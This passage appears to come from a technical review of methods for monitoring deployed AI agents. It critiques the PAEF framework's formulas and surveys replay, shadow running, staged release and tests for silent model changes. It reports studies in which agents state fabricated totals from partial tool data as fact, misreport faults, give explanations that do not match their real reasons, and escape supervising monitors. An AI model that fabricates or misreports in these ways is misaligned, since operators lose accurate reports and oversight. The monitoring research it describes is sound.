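The first measure targets cascading errors. Each step i of a run reports a confidence c<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1. If any step before the last falls below a threshold, PAEF flags the run and averages the confidence of all the steps after the first doubtful one. Pandey calls this average the coherence illusion score, or CIS. The overall score is

cascade score = mean confidence − 0.5 × CIS

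He simulated a five-step pipeline that identifies a client, fetches a profile, scores the risk, applies rules and formats the output:

| Simulated run | Mean confidence | CIS | Published score | Score by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.906 | 0 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| Step 1 at 0.31 | 0.762 | 0.875 | 0.462 | 0.325 |
| Step 2 at 0.28 | 0.764 | 0.887 | 0.464 | 0.321 |
| Steps 1 and 3 low | 0.650 | 0.738 | 0.350 | 0.281 |

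The published scores don't follow from the formula. In all three faulty runs the score is the mean confidence minus exactly 0.300, so the code may subtract a fixed penalty. An operator who already has the mean would then learn from the score only whether the run was flagged.

A worse problem with the stated formula is that confident later steps can raise the score. With the doubt at step 1 of 5, the formula simplifies to 0.2 × c<sub>1</sub> + 0.3 × CIS. If the later steps carried the doubt forward and reported 0.40 each instead of 0.875, the score would fall from 0.325 to 0.182, and the run would look less healthy for preserving its uncertainty. The formula penalises overconfidence only if fewer than half the steps come after the doubtful one.

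The flag would also miss the case that inspired it, because in Pandey's example the pipeline chose the near-duplicate client with high confidence and no step fell below the threshold. It fires on good work too. If the refund agent is unsure which bottle leaks, asks the customer and then proceeds with confidence, PAEF marks the run because one step fell below the threshold. Pandey's description exempts steps that backtrack, but the formula has no term for backtracking.

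Independent work points to the same weakness. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that calibrated confidence at each step does not ensure calibrated confidence in the whole run, because an agent can fail at a step, retry or replan, and still succeed. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found that a model's confidence in its own words is not enough to identify failures in long runs.

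In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well an agent's confidence at each step predicts whether its final answer is right. Five open models answered hard research questions from three benchmarks by searching the web and stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. At the last step, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, none of the signals they tested exceeded 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70.

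Their explanation is that agents change direction. On BrowseComp, a test that requires persistent web browsing, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit switch such as "let me try a different approach", and the average run had 8.5. Confidence in an abandoned line of search predicts little about whether the final answer is correct. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last switch and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it.

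PAEF's flag for any doubtful step so far amounts to a threshold on the lowest confidence so far. Li and colleagues tested that quantity, and it raised the halfway AUC only from 0.60 to 0.62. The flag also excludes the last step, which is the most informative one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a fixed pipeline like Pandey's can't change direction, so an early doubt may matter more there. For agents that can change direction, Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final confidence and restarting the run if it is low, which worked better in their experiments than intervening midway. A refund agent would have to check its confidence and restart before issuing the payment.

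### Partial tool responses

The second measure sorts tool calls into successful, failed and partial, where a partial response has the right format but lacks some of the data. The partial response rate, PRR, is the share of calls that are partial. Pandey combines it with ρ, the correlation between slow tools and falling decision quality. Slowness here means the 95th percentile of response time, the time that the slowest 5% of calls exceed:

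tool score = 1 − PRR × (1 + max(ρ, 0))

The failing service that he simulated goes through four stages:

| Stage | Accuracy, set in advance | PRR | Published score | ρ needed to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 4% | 0.940 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 22% | 0.650 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% | 0.320 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 58% | 0.110 | 0.53 |

PAEF triggers an alarm at stage 2, when the partial response rate passes 20%. Pandey doesn't report ρ, so the last column shows the values the formula would require.

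The formula leaves out failed calls, so a tool that fails every time gets a perfect score of 1. An agent that skips a slow lookup under load can also get a perfect score, because a skipped lookup produces no partial response and the formula then multiplies the correlation by zero. Operators should therefore track the failure rate, the partial response rate and the correlation with latency separately.

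Partial responses probably do more harm than the simulation assumes. Between its first and last stages, PRR rises by 54 points and accuracy falls by three, so at most about one in 18 of the additional partial responses leads to a wrong decision. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected faults into the tools of four agents that worked with real files and databases. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. In one run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 from half the rows, when the correct total was $48,750. When a tool refused access outright, only about 15% of runs ended in such an answer, and the agent usually reported the failure honestly.

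The 38.3% even includes some runs in which the fault never occurred or changed nothing. On the other hand, the experimenters aimed the fault at a call the task relied on, and real faults won't always hit such a call. The true harm for a given shop lies somewhere between the two studies' figures, and the greater it is, the more likely an ordinary audit is to detect it.

### How to recognise a partial response

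PAEF relies on the label "partial" already being supplied. Pandey assigned it in the simulation, but a live tool that returns a stale copy reports success. The usual tool error rate also misses the stale copy. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) defines that rate as counting only results that carry an error status.

An agent's own reports of problems are unreliable. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in 24 tasks and ran six models on them. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault, so the 58.8% overstates how often they recognised the wrong value. An instruction to check every result made no difference. When Kaynar and colleagues had a stronger model supervise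 agents, wrong answers after partial data fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The supervisor engaged after error messages, but it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data.

Rules learned from healthy runs detect silent faults better than format checks alone. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) recorded what tools normally return and made a rule of every pattern that always held, such as a price being positive or a reply repeating the order number in the request. These rules caught 79.6% of planted silent faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of healthy results. An earlier check of the format alone caught 55% and wrongly flagged 18%.

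Those error rates affect the measured PRR, so PAEF's threshold has to be set for the detector in use. If they held for the simulated service, the learned rules would give a PRR of 4.5% at stage 1 and 18.6% at stage 2. Despite the clear rise, the alarm would not go off, because the PRR stays below the 20% limit. The format check would give 19.5% at stage 1, when the tool is healthy, and 26.1% at stage 2.

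Detection also depends on the kind of fault. When Panthi and Abdelfattah planted faults modelled on the incidents in Wu's assistant, the learned rules flagged only 46% of them. A stale order record would pass these rules because last night's copy has a positive price and the right order number. The shop would still need its check on the record's age.

Telling the agent about a flagged result can help it recover. On the hardest tasks in the ToolMaze benchmark, completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1% when the agent received a warning with a list of other tools it could use. A warning without the list made no measurable difference.

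### Variety of outputs

The third measure targets output collapse and, less directly, proxy goals. It rests mainly on entropy, which measures how evenly outputs spread over K categories. With p<sub>k</sub> as the share of category k,

H = −(1/log K) × Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub>

H is 1 when all categories are equally common and approaches 0 when one dominates. Pandey adds a diversity score (the number of different categories divided by the number of outputs) and a repeat rate based on the most common category. PAEF subtracts the repeat rate from 1, then takes a weighted average of the three.

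He simulated five weeks with 100 outputs each. The last column recalculates the entropy with K fixed at the original 20 categories:

| Week | Categories in use | Accuracy, set in advance | Diversity | Repeat rate | Published entropy | Entropy with K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.965 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.979 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.080 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.62 |
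| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.080 | 0.300 | 0.973 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 0.867 | 0.32 |

The published entropy barely changes as categories disappear. It is still 0.867 after 17 of 20 are gone, and it is higher in week 4 than in the healthy first week. K counts only the categories still present, so H measures how evenly the agent uses the remaining ones. If only one category remained, log K would be zero and H would be undefined. With K fixed at 20, entropy falls to 0.62 in week 3 and 0.32 in week 5, as an operator would want.

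Pandey also claims that entropy falls one or two evaluation cycles before accuracy does. The simulation can't support this, because accuracy never falls by more than two points. He says he has seen this lead in production but gives no data.

The other two scores have problems too. Diversity depends on the number of outputs, so if the same 20 categories appear among 200 outputs instead of 100, the score halves. The formula for the repeat rate divides the count of the most common category by at most 20. In week 5 that category has about 60 outputs, so the formula gives about 3, but the published rate is 1.000.

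Even a corrected entropy can miss a large change in behavior. If the refund agent goes from approving 80% of requests and handing 20% to a person to doing the reverse, entropy stays at 0.72, because the formula ignores which category is which. A comparison with the baseline would detect the reversal, with a Population Stability Index of 1.66. Entropy can also drop for a good reason, such as a product recall that makes most refunds legitimate. Its one advantage over a baseline comparison is that it summarizes many categories in one number without needing a reference period.

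### Reasons that don't drive the decision

To test an explanation, PAEF changes the inputs that the explanation names and records how far the prediction moves. The consistency score is (r + 1)/2, where r is the rank correlation between the inputs' claimed importance and their measured effects. PAEF flags the explanation if this score is below 0.5 and removing the top-ranked input moves the prediction by less than 0.05.

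Pandey built a risk model that relies mostly on how fast a customer makes transactions (weight 0.55) and hardly at all on geography (weight 0.05). An explanation that ranked geography first scored 0.357. PAEF flagged the explanation because removing geography moved the prediction by only 0.036, while removing transaction speed moved it by 0.451. The decision was correct throughout, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the false explanation.

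A correct explanation scored 0.907 instead of the 1.0 expected for a perfect ranking, so the code probably correlates the values themselves and not their ranks. An explanation that wrongly put geography second scored almost the same, 0.901, so the test detects a false main reason but misses a false second one.

The idea also applies to agents that explain themselves in words. If the refund agent says it refused because the order is 45 days old, the shop can rerun the request on a copy of its systems with the order at 12 days. If the agent still refuses, its explanation may be false, or the agent may have had a second sufficient reason, such as a missing confirmation. In the second case, removing either reason alone changes nothing, so PAEF's test would flag a true explanation. Language models' outputs also vary between runs, so the shop has to repeat both versions several times.

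### Agreement across entry points

The last measure takes pairs of requests that mean the same but arrive differently, for example as a chat message and as a completed web form. The agreement rate is the share of pairs that get the same decision. PAEF multiplies it by the average similarity of the two requests, calculated from their embeddings:

consistency score = agreement rate × mean similarity of the paired requests

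The second factor lowers the score when equivalent requests look different, as a chat message and a form do by design. If their average similarity is 0.6, an agent that decides every pair identically still scores only 0.6. A shop could raise its score by testing only requests that look alike, but those are the least likely to reveal a problem. The agreement rate alone is the better measure. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that act, and counts two requests as equivalent if they should leave the system in the same final state, whatever the agent writes along the way.

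Agreement between entry points should be compared with agreement between repeated runs through one entry point, because an agent may decide the same request differently from run to run. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in exactly the same state only 63.3% of the time. Simple decisions should match more often than that, but if an agent approves a particular request nine times in ten, two runs will still give the same decision only 82% of the time. If chat and form agree on 82% of such requests, the entry point has no effect.

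High agreement isn't enough either, since an agent that approves everything would also have perfect agreement. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) controls for this by rewriting problems in seven ways that preserve the meaning and one way that changes it and should therefore change the answer.

Pandey reports no numbers for this measure and no separate experiments for shortcuts under load or proxy goals. He treats the simulations of tool degradation and output collapse as support for both failure modes, but neither simulation includes the long-term outcome that would reveal a proxy goal.

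### Joining signals that each look healthy

These errors don't undermine the preprint's most useful idea. Pandey observes that in most of his failure modes, one metric stays normal while another, often in a different team's system, gets worse. An operator who combines the two can find faults that neither reveals alone.

Suppose the shop's order tool is slow for 5% of requests. After a short wait, the agent falls back on a cached record, and its error rate on those requests is 30% instead of 10%. Customers don't wait longer than usual, and the log contains no errors. The weekly audit of 700 decisions finds about 77 mistakes instead of 70, which is within normal variation.

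If the shop also stores the tool's response time with each run, it can split the audit into slow and fast groups. About 35 of the 700 decisions fall in the slow group. A healthy agent would make three or four mistakes there, and this one makes ten or eleven. A healthy agent would make ten or more in only about 0.2% of weeks, so a single week with that many is strong evidence. This is the same method as reporting accuracy by cohort, with cohorts defined by the state of the tools.

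This works better than the correlation in PAEF's tool score, which uses averages over whole periods and so loses the information about which runs were slow. Collecting 12 weekly averages takes about three months, and with that many, a correlation has to exceed 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

Tools may be slower and orders harder on busy days, so the shop should compare slow and fast runs on the same kind of order. It also needs to know which decisions were wrong. Where labels are missing, Pandey uses signals such as how often a person overrides the decision, which are available sooner but are less informative.

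The practical obstacle to combining these measures is often organisational. Response times, audit results and customer retention may be stored in three systems that record at different intervals, and Pandey leaves open who should be responsible for combining them. A shared run identifier in all three systems at least makes it possible to join the records.

### Access and thresholds

PAEF needs more data than many operators have. The cascade measure requires a confidence value from every step, and the explanation test requires control over the model's inputs. Pandey says the measures of variety and agreement still apply in full to an agent that reveals only its final output. He doesn't say whether the tool measure does, but it needs a log of tool calls, which an outside customer of a finished agent usually can't see.

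The thresholds are rules of thumb, as he acknowledges, and each operator has to tune them against known outcomes. His experiments include only one healthy pipeline, one healthy tool stage, two healthy weeks of output and one fully correct explanation, which is far too few to estimate how often PAEF would raise a false alarm. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the framework on live traffic. Running five scores side by side also makes false alarms more frequent. If each score independently gave one every 200 days, the shop would investigate a healthy agent about every 40 days.

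## Test tasks, replay and staged release on live systems

Pandey's measures depend on the requests that customers send, so a score can change because the customers changed, even if the agent did not. The shop can reduce this ambiguity by sending the live agent requests with known answers, giving the same requests to two versions of the agent, or splitting its customers at random between two versions.

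### Fixed tasks on the live system

Suppose the shop creates 50 test customers, each with orders in the real order system and a payment card that belongs to the shop. Every night, a program submits their refund requests through the chat window that real customers use, then checks the payment system for the correct refunds. The shop compares the number of passes with the totals from earlier nights.

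This test uses the real tools, so it fails on the first night after the order tool switches to cents. Like any fixed test, it still doesn't detect that customers' requests have become harder or that the refund window has changed.

Test data becomes outdated. A bottle delivered 12 days before the first test is outside the 30-day window three weeks later, so the shop has to create new test orders each night. The selection of tasks also becomes outdated, but more slowly. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) warns that new tools and habits can make past workloads a poor guide to current ones. The shop can add recent live failures every month, but it should keep a core set of tasks unchanged so that scores remain comparable.

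If developers adjust the prompt until the agent passes all 50 tasks in a fixed test, the score will rise more than the agent's real accuracy. Keeping some tasks hidden from the developers helps. A dishonest model provider is harder to guard against. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that such a provider could recognise unusual test queries and send only those to the genuine model, so test requests should look like ordinary ones.

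Frequent testing costs money. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, a project that ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day. It ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A company could easily afford that, but testing a whole agent costs more per task because each task takes several model calls.

### Replaying recorded requests

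In replay, a new version of the agent handles recorded requests. In what *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls mock replay, the new version also receives the recorded tool results, and software compares its conclusions with the old ones. The shop can use mock replay to test a new prompt on last week's requests without paying any refunds.

Replay also saves reviewers time because, as in *RADE*, they only need to inspect requests where the two versions disagree. The shop should also rerun the old version instead of relying on its recorded decisions. The documentation of *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment because the provider may have changed the model since.

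Mock replay can't reveal a fault in a tool, because the recorded results replace the tool. It also fails when the new version does something the old one didn't. In the run that refunded the wrong bottle, the old agent fetched the latest order without asking which bottle leaked. If the new version asks, the recording contains no answer. The software can stop and leave the outcome unknown, supply the customer's next recorded message, which answers a different question, or let a language model play the customer, whose mistakes affect the result.

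Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how soon this happens. Two Qwen models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, worked on programming tasks. Gonuguntla rebuilt the environment at a chosen step, let either the same model or the other one continue, and measured the share of the remaining recorded actions that still matched before the first difference:

| Model before → after the chosen step | After 30% of the run | After 70% of the run |
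|---|---|---|
| Small → small | 27% | 63% |
| Small → large | 3% | 34% |
| Large → large | 74% | 86% |
| Large → small | 8% | 39% |

After an early switch, more than 90% of the recording no longer matched what the agent did. The measure is strict, since a differently worded command that reads the same file counts as a difference. The models also solved at most 3% of the tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often replay would mispredict a capable agent's success. But the first row shows that a replay can diverge early even when nobody has changed the model.

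Replay works better as a test of the code around the model. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) recorded six simulated incidents, including one where an agent mistook the order number for the refund amount. Their method supplies the recorded model output up to a chosen point and runs the new code from there. In the refund case, the tool receives the same incorrect amount, and the test passes only if the tool now refuses it.

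Chawla and Koul then made 192 small edits to the repaired tools, such as changing a comparison sign. Their tests detected 51. Of the rest, 110 had no effect when run on the recorded inputs, and 31 changed only details such as a status label. None of the undetected edits let the recorded unsafe action through. A test that took every result from the recording, including the tool's, detected no edits because the tool's code never ran. The model's replies were simulated, so these results don't show how well the method works with a live model.

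### Running a new version in the shadow of the old one

In shadow mode, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it, a new agent runs in parallel with the current one, but users see only the current agent's output. The shop compares the refunds the two versions would have paid. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends the method for high-risk medical uses because it allows assessment without risk to patients.

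The new version receives today's requests and can look up records that the old version never opened, so it can get further through a task than it could in a replay. It still can't ask the customer a question, and the shop has to block its refund calls. Any step after a blocked call depends on an invented reply.

The two versions can also interfere with each other. If the current agent pays a refund before the shadow agent opens the order, the shadow agent will find the refund already paid and refuse the request. Both decisions are right, but the comparison records a disagreement. Giving both versions a copy of the order record as it was when the request arrived avoids this, but it doesn't test the live order tool.

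Both versions can be wrong even when they agree. If both read the old refund policy, they will make the same mistake. Shadow running also roughly doubles the cost of model calls, unless the shop shadows only a sample of requests.

### Releasing to a small share of customers

Only a real release shows how customers respond to the new version. In a staged release, also called a canary release, a small share of customers gets the new version while the rest keep the old one. If the shop assigns customers at random, those who keep the old version serve as a control group. A busy weekend or a slow order tool affects both groups, so a lasting difference in errors or complaints probably comes from the new version. Assigning by customer rather than by request also ensures that a customer who writes twice gets the same version both times.

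*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests giving the new version 5–10% of traffic and watching response times, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. For the shop, 10% over 48 hours is about 286 requests. Even if auditors checked every decision in both groups, the smallest rise in errors the shop could reliably detect would be from 10% to about 15%. Detecting a rise to 13% would take about five days of requests, plus three days to get the labels. The two-day period can reveal a crash or a large number of wrong refusals, but it will usually miss a milder fault.

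*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) argues that a live experiment catches failures on unusual documents that a curated test set lacks. The experiment can do so only if such documents arrive during the trial. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 has a 75% chance of not appearing in a trial of 286 requests.

If the release goes badly, the shop can restore the old version, but *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that this doesn't undo effects outside the system, such as payments. For agents that change records, the paper suggests shadow running or human approval of each action as alternatives. It also asks operators to decide beforehand which result will stop the release and who has the authority to stop it. That rule would have been useful at OpenAI in April 2025, when testers had doubts about GPT-4o but the A/B results were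 favourable.

The four designs detect different faults in the refund agent:

| Fault | Fixed live tasks | Mock replay | Shadow running | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new prompt makes the agent skip the policy | Yes, if a task depends on the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes, if enough cases arrive |
| The new version asks a question that customers misread | Unlikely | No | No | Yes |
| The order tool starts to return cents | Yes | No | No, both versions are wrong | No, both groups suffer |
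| The provider updates the model behind both versions | Yes, if a task is affected | Only against old recorded decisions | No | No |
| The refund window shrinks and nobody updates the policy | No | No | No | No |

For the last fault, the shop needs someone who knows the new rule to audit live decisions.

### When a provider changes the model

Three of the designs compare versions of the shop's own software, so they are poorly suited to a change that a model provider makes without notice. The best-known early evidence that such changes matter comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

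The June version called almost every number composite, so its lower score didn't simply reflect worse arithmetic. (The paper puts the share at 99.7%, but its two components, 49.9% and 48.8%, add up to 98.7%.) By the component figures, it recognised only 12 of the 500 primes. It would have scored 2.4% on a test of only primes and 99.8% on a test of only composite numbers, so the size of the drop depended heavily on the mix of questions.

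The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. This instruction raised accuracy by 24 points in March, but in June the model did not follow it, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The comparison shows how much an update can change, but it isn't evidence of a silent change under an unchanged name, because OpenAI offered the two dated versions separately.

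A later test for silent changes, introduced in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), compares ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a provider with the same number from a trusted copy of the model. It counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token. If answers from the same source match each other more than they match answers from the other source, the two sources probably differ. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected a median of 77.4% of changes such as compression of the model or hidden watermarks. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

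*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It also found large differences between copies of the same model at reputable providers, probably because they ran different software. A flag therefore doesn't prove that a provider has swapped the model.

Checks that need only one token per request are much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a model the letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. This method detected small artificial changes to five open models with an AUC of 0.92, and running it every hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. A set of 100 algebra questions had an AUC of 0.88 and would cost $332 a year on the same schedule.

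The researchers monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per service per year. None were in OpenAI's 19 services, although about six would be expected at that rate. Nobody confirmed the suspected changes. Two providers didn't reply, and two declined to give details. The method needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the services on the OpenRouter marketplace returned.

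Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). They look for prompts on which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, even with random sampling turned off. A tiny change to the model can break the tie. Each check sends five such prompts three times each. If an unchanged model returns each token half the time, its three answers to one prompt all match 25% of the time, but they match on all five prompts only 0.1% of the time. In 23 days, they found lasting changes at eight of 53 services. One matched a public notice that the provider had redirected requests to a different model.

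A larger sample can help identify the replacement model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a service to pick from short lists, such as numbers or colours, 50 times for each of five prompts. Models differ in which items they pick most often. When the researchers completely replaced one of 16 models with another, the test's verdicts were over 99.5% correct for each of the four models they examined closely. This average is a poor measure of false alarms, because 15 of every 16 comparisons involved a real replacement. Even if the test caught every replacement, it could have raised a false alarm in up to 8% of honest cases.

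Providers may also replace a model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model and counts the extreme cases. This requires a copy of that model, so it works only for open models. With 200 requests, the test detected a provider replacing 10% of answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. False alarms at 26 honest services stayed below 7%. But in one setting, the test never detected replacement with an older version of the same model, even with 400 requests.

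| Test | New requests per check | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | Compression and watermarks | 77% detected (median) |
| Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues | 10 | Very small changes to open models | AUC 0.92 |
| Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues | 15 | Very small changes to open models | AUC 0.90 |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | Complete replacement | Over 99.5% correct for four models |
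| *API-TAIL* | 200 | Replacement of 10% of answers | At least 69% detected in 13 of 16 settings |

The results can't be used to rank the tests, because some changes are harder to detect than others. None of the tests measures whether refunds have become less accurate, and some flag changes that hardly matter. When Miao and colleagues kept the same model but changed its settings, for example by requiring a certain answer format, their test flagged DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of audits.

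The shop can run a cheap check every hour and run its 50 refund tasks when the check raises an alarm. It should first rule out its own changes as the cause. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends keeping approved versions of prompts and settings and regularly comparing the live configuration with them.

### Storage, scoring, alerts and privacy

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that logging every step a bank's agents take would become too expensive to be practical, but gives no figures. The cost depends mostly on the length of the runs. Chawla and Koul's recordings took at most 1.44 kilobytes per model or tool call. With 12 calls per run, the shop's 10,000 weekly runs would fill about nine gigabytes a year. Real prompts are longer than those in the experiment, but storage would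 still be cheap.

Suppose a programming agent's history grows to 200,000 tokens over 100 steps. Software that saves the full prompt at every step stores about 40 megabytes per run. Saving only the new text takes less than one megabyte.

The cost of scoring grows the same way. Miao and colleagues list September 2026 prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. If each refund trace has 5,000 tokens and each verdict has 500, judging all 10,000 runs costs $150 a week. Reading the programming agent's trace once costs about $0.40. Judging each step separately, with all the history before it, costs about $20 per run, though discounts for repeated text would lower the $20 figure.

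Monitoring takes less computing if a light check screens all traffic and only suspicious cases get in-depth analysis. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this approach to cut the computing overhead of its classifiers for harmful content from 23% to about 1%. The drawback is that any harmful content the first check misses never gets the in-depth analysis.

Reviewers' time is likely to cost the shop more than either. A judge model that wrongly flags 5% of good runs produces almost 500 false flags a week. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes two people working full time. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore recommend closer monitoring of agents that can do more harm.

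Privacy limits what reviewers may read. Recordings can contain personal data, so Chawla and Koul's software removes sensitive values before it saves anything. Removing too much makes faults harder to find. If the shop deletes every customer's name and email, it can't tell whether the same person received two refunds. Replacing each customer with a consistent code preserves that link, but the free text of a complaint may still identify someone. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the failures they were investigating.

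### Mixing random and suspicious runs

An operator who can't review everything will want to start with the runs that look most suspicious. Suppose an automatic check marks 500 of the shop's 10,000 weekly runs as suspicious. Of these, 40% are wrong, compared with 2% of the other 9,500. The true failure rate is 3.9%, but the shop doesn't know this and can review only 200 runs:

| Runs reviewed | Failures found, on average | Estimated failure rate | Standard error |
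|---|---|---|---|
| 200 suspicious | 80 | None for all runs | – |
| 200 random | 8 | 3.9% | 1.4 points |
| 100 suspicious, 100 random from the rest | 42 | 3.9% | 1.4 points |

The mixed sample finds five times as many failures as the random one and estimates the rate just as precisely. The shop can't simply divide 42 by 200, which would give 21%. It has to weight each group by its share of all runs:

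failure rate = 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%

The random sample is also the only way to catch faults that the automatic check misses, such as an outdated refund window. If failures among the unmarked runs rise from 2% to 7%, reviewers will find about seven in their random sample of 100 instead of two. Reviewing only the marked runs would not reveal this increase.

### What official guidance requires

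The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. They must also state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Providers choose the metrics, and the Act sets no sample size, false-alarm rate or maximum detection delay. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

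The Act generally gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases. The deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that takes two months to notice one can still report it on time.

In its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to monitor systems in production and plan their response to incidents. The framework doesn't prescribe metrics or delays. In their 2026 report for NIST, Rao and colleagues describe the difficulties of monitoring but don't set requirements.

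AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance* recommends scoring a sample of live runs, having people periodically check the scores, and raising alerts when a score crosses a threshold or keeps getting worse. It doesn't specify the threshold or how long a decline should last before an alert, so each operator has to set these based on how many runs it can label and how much harm a late alert would do.
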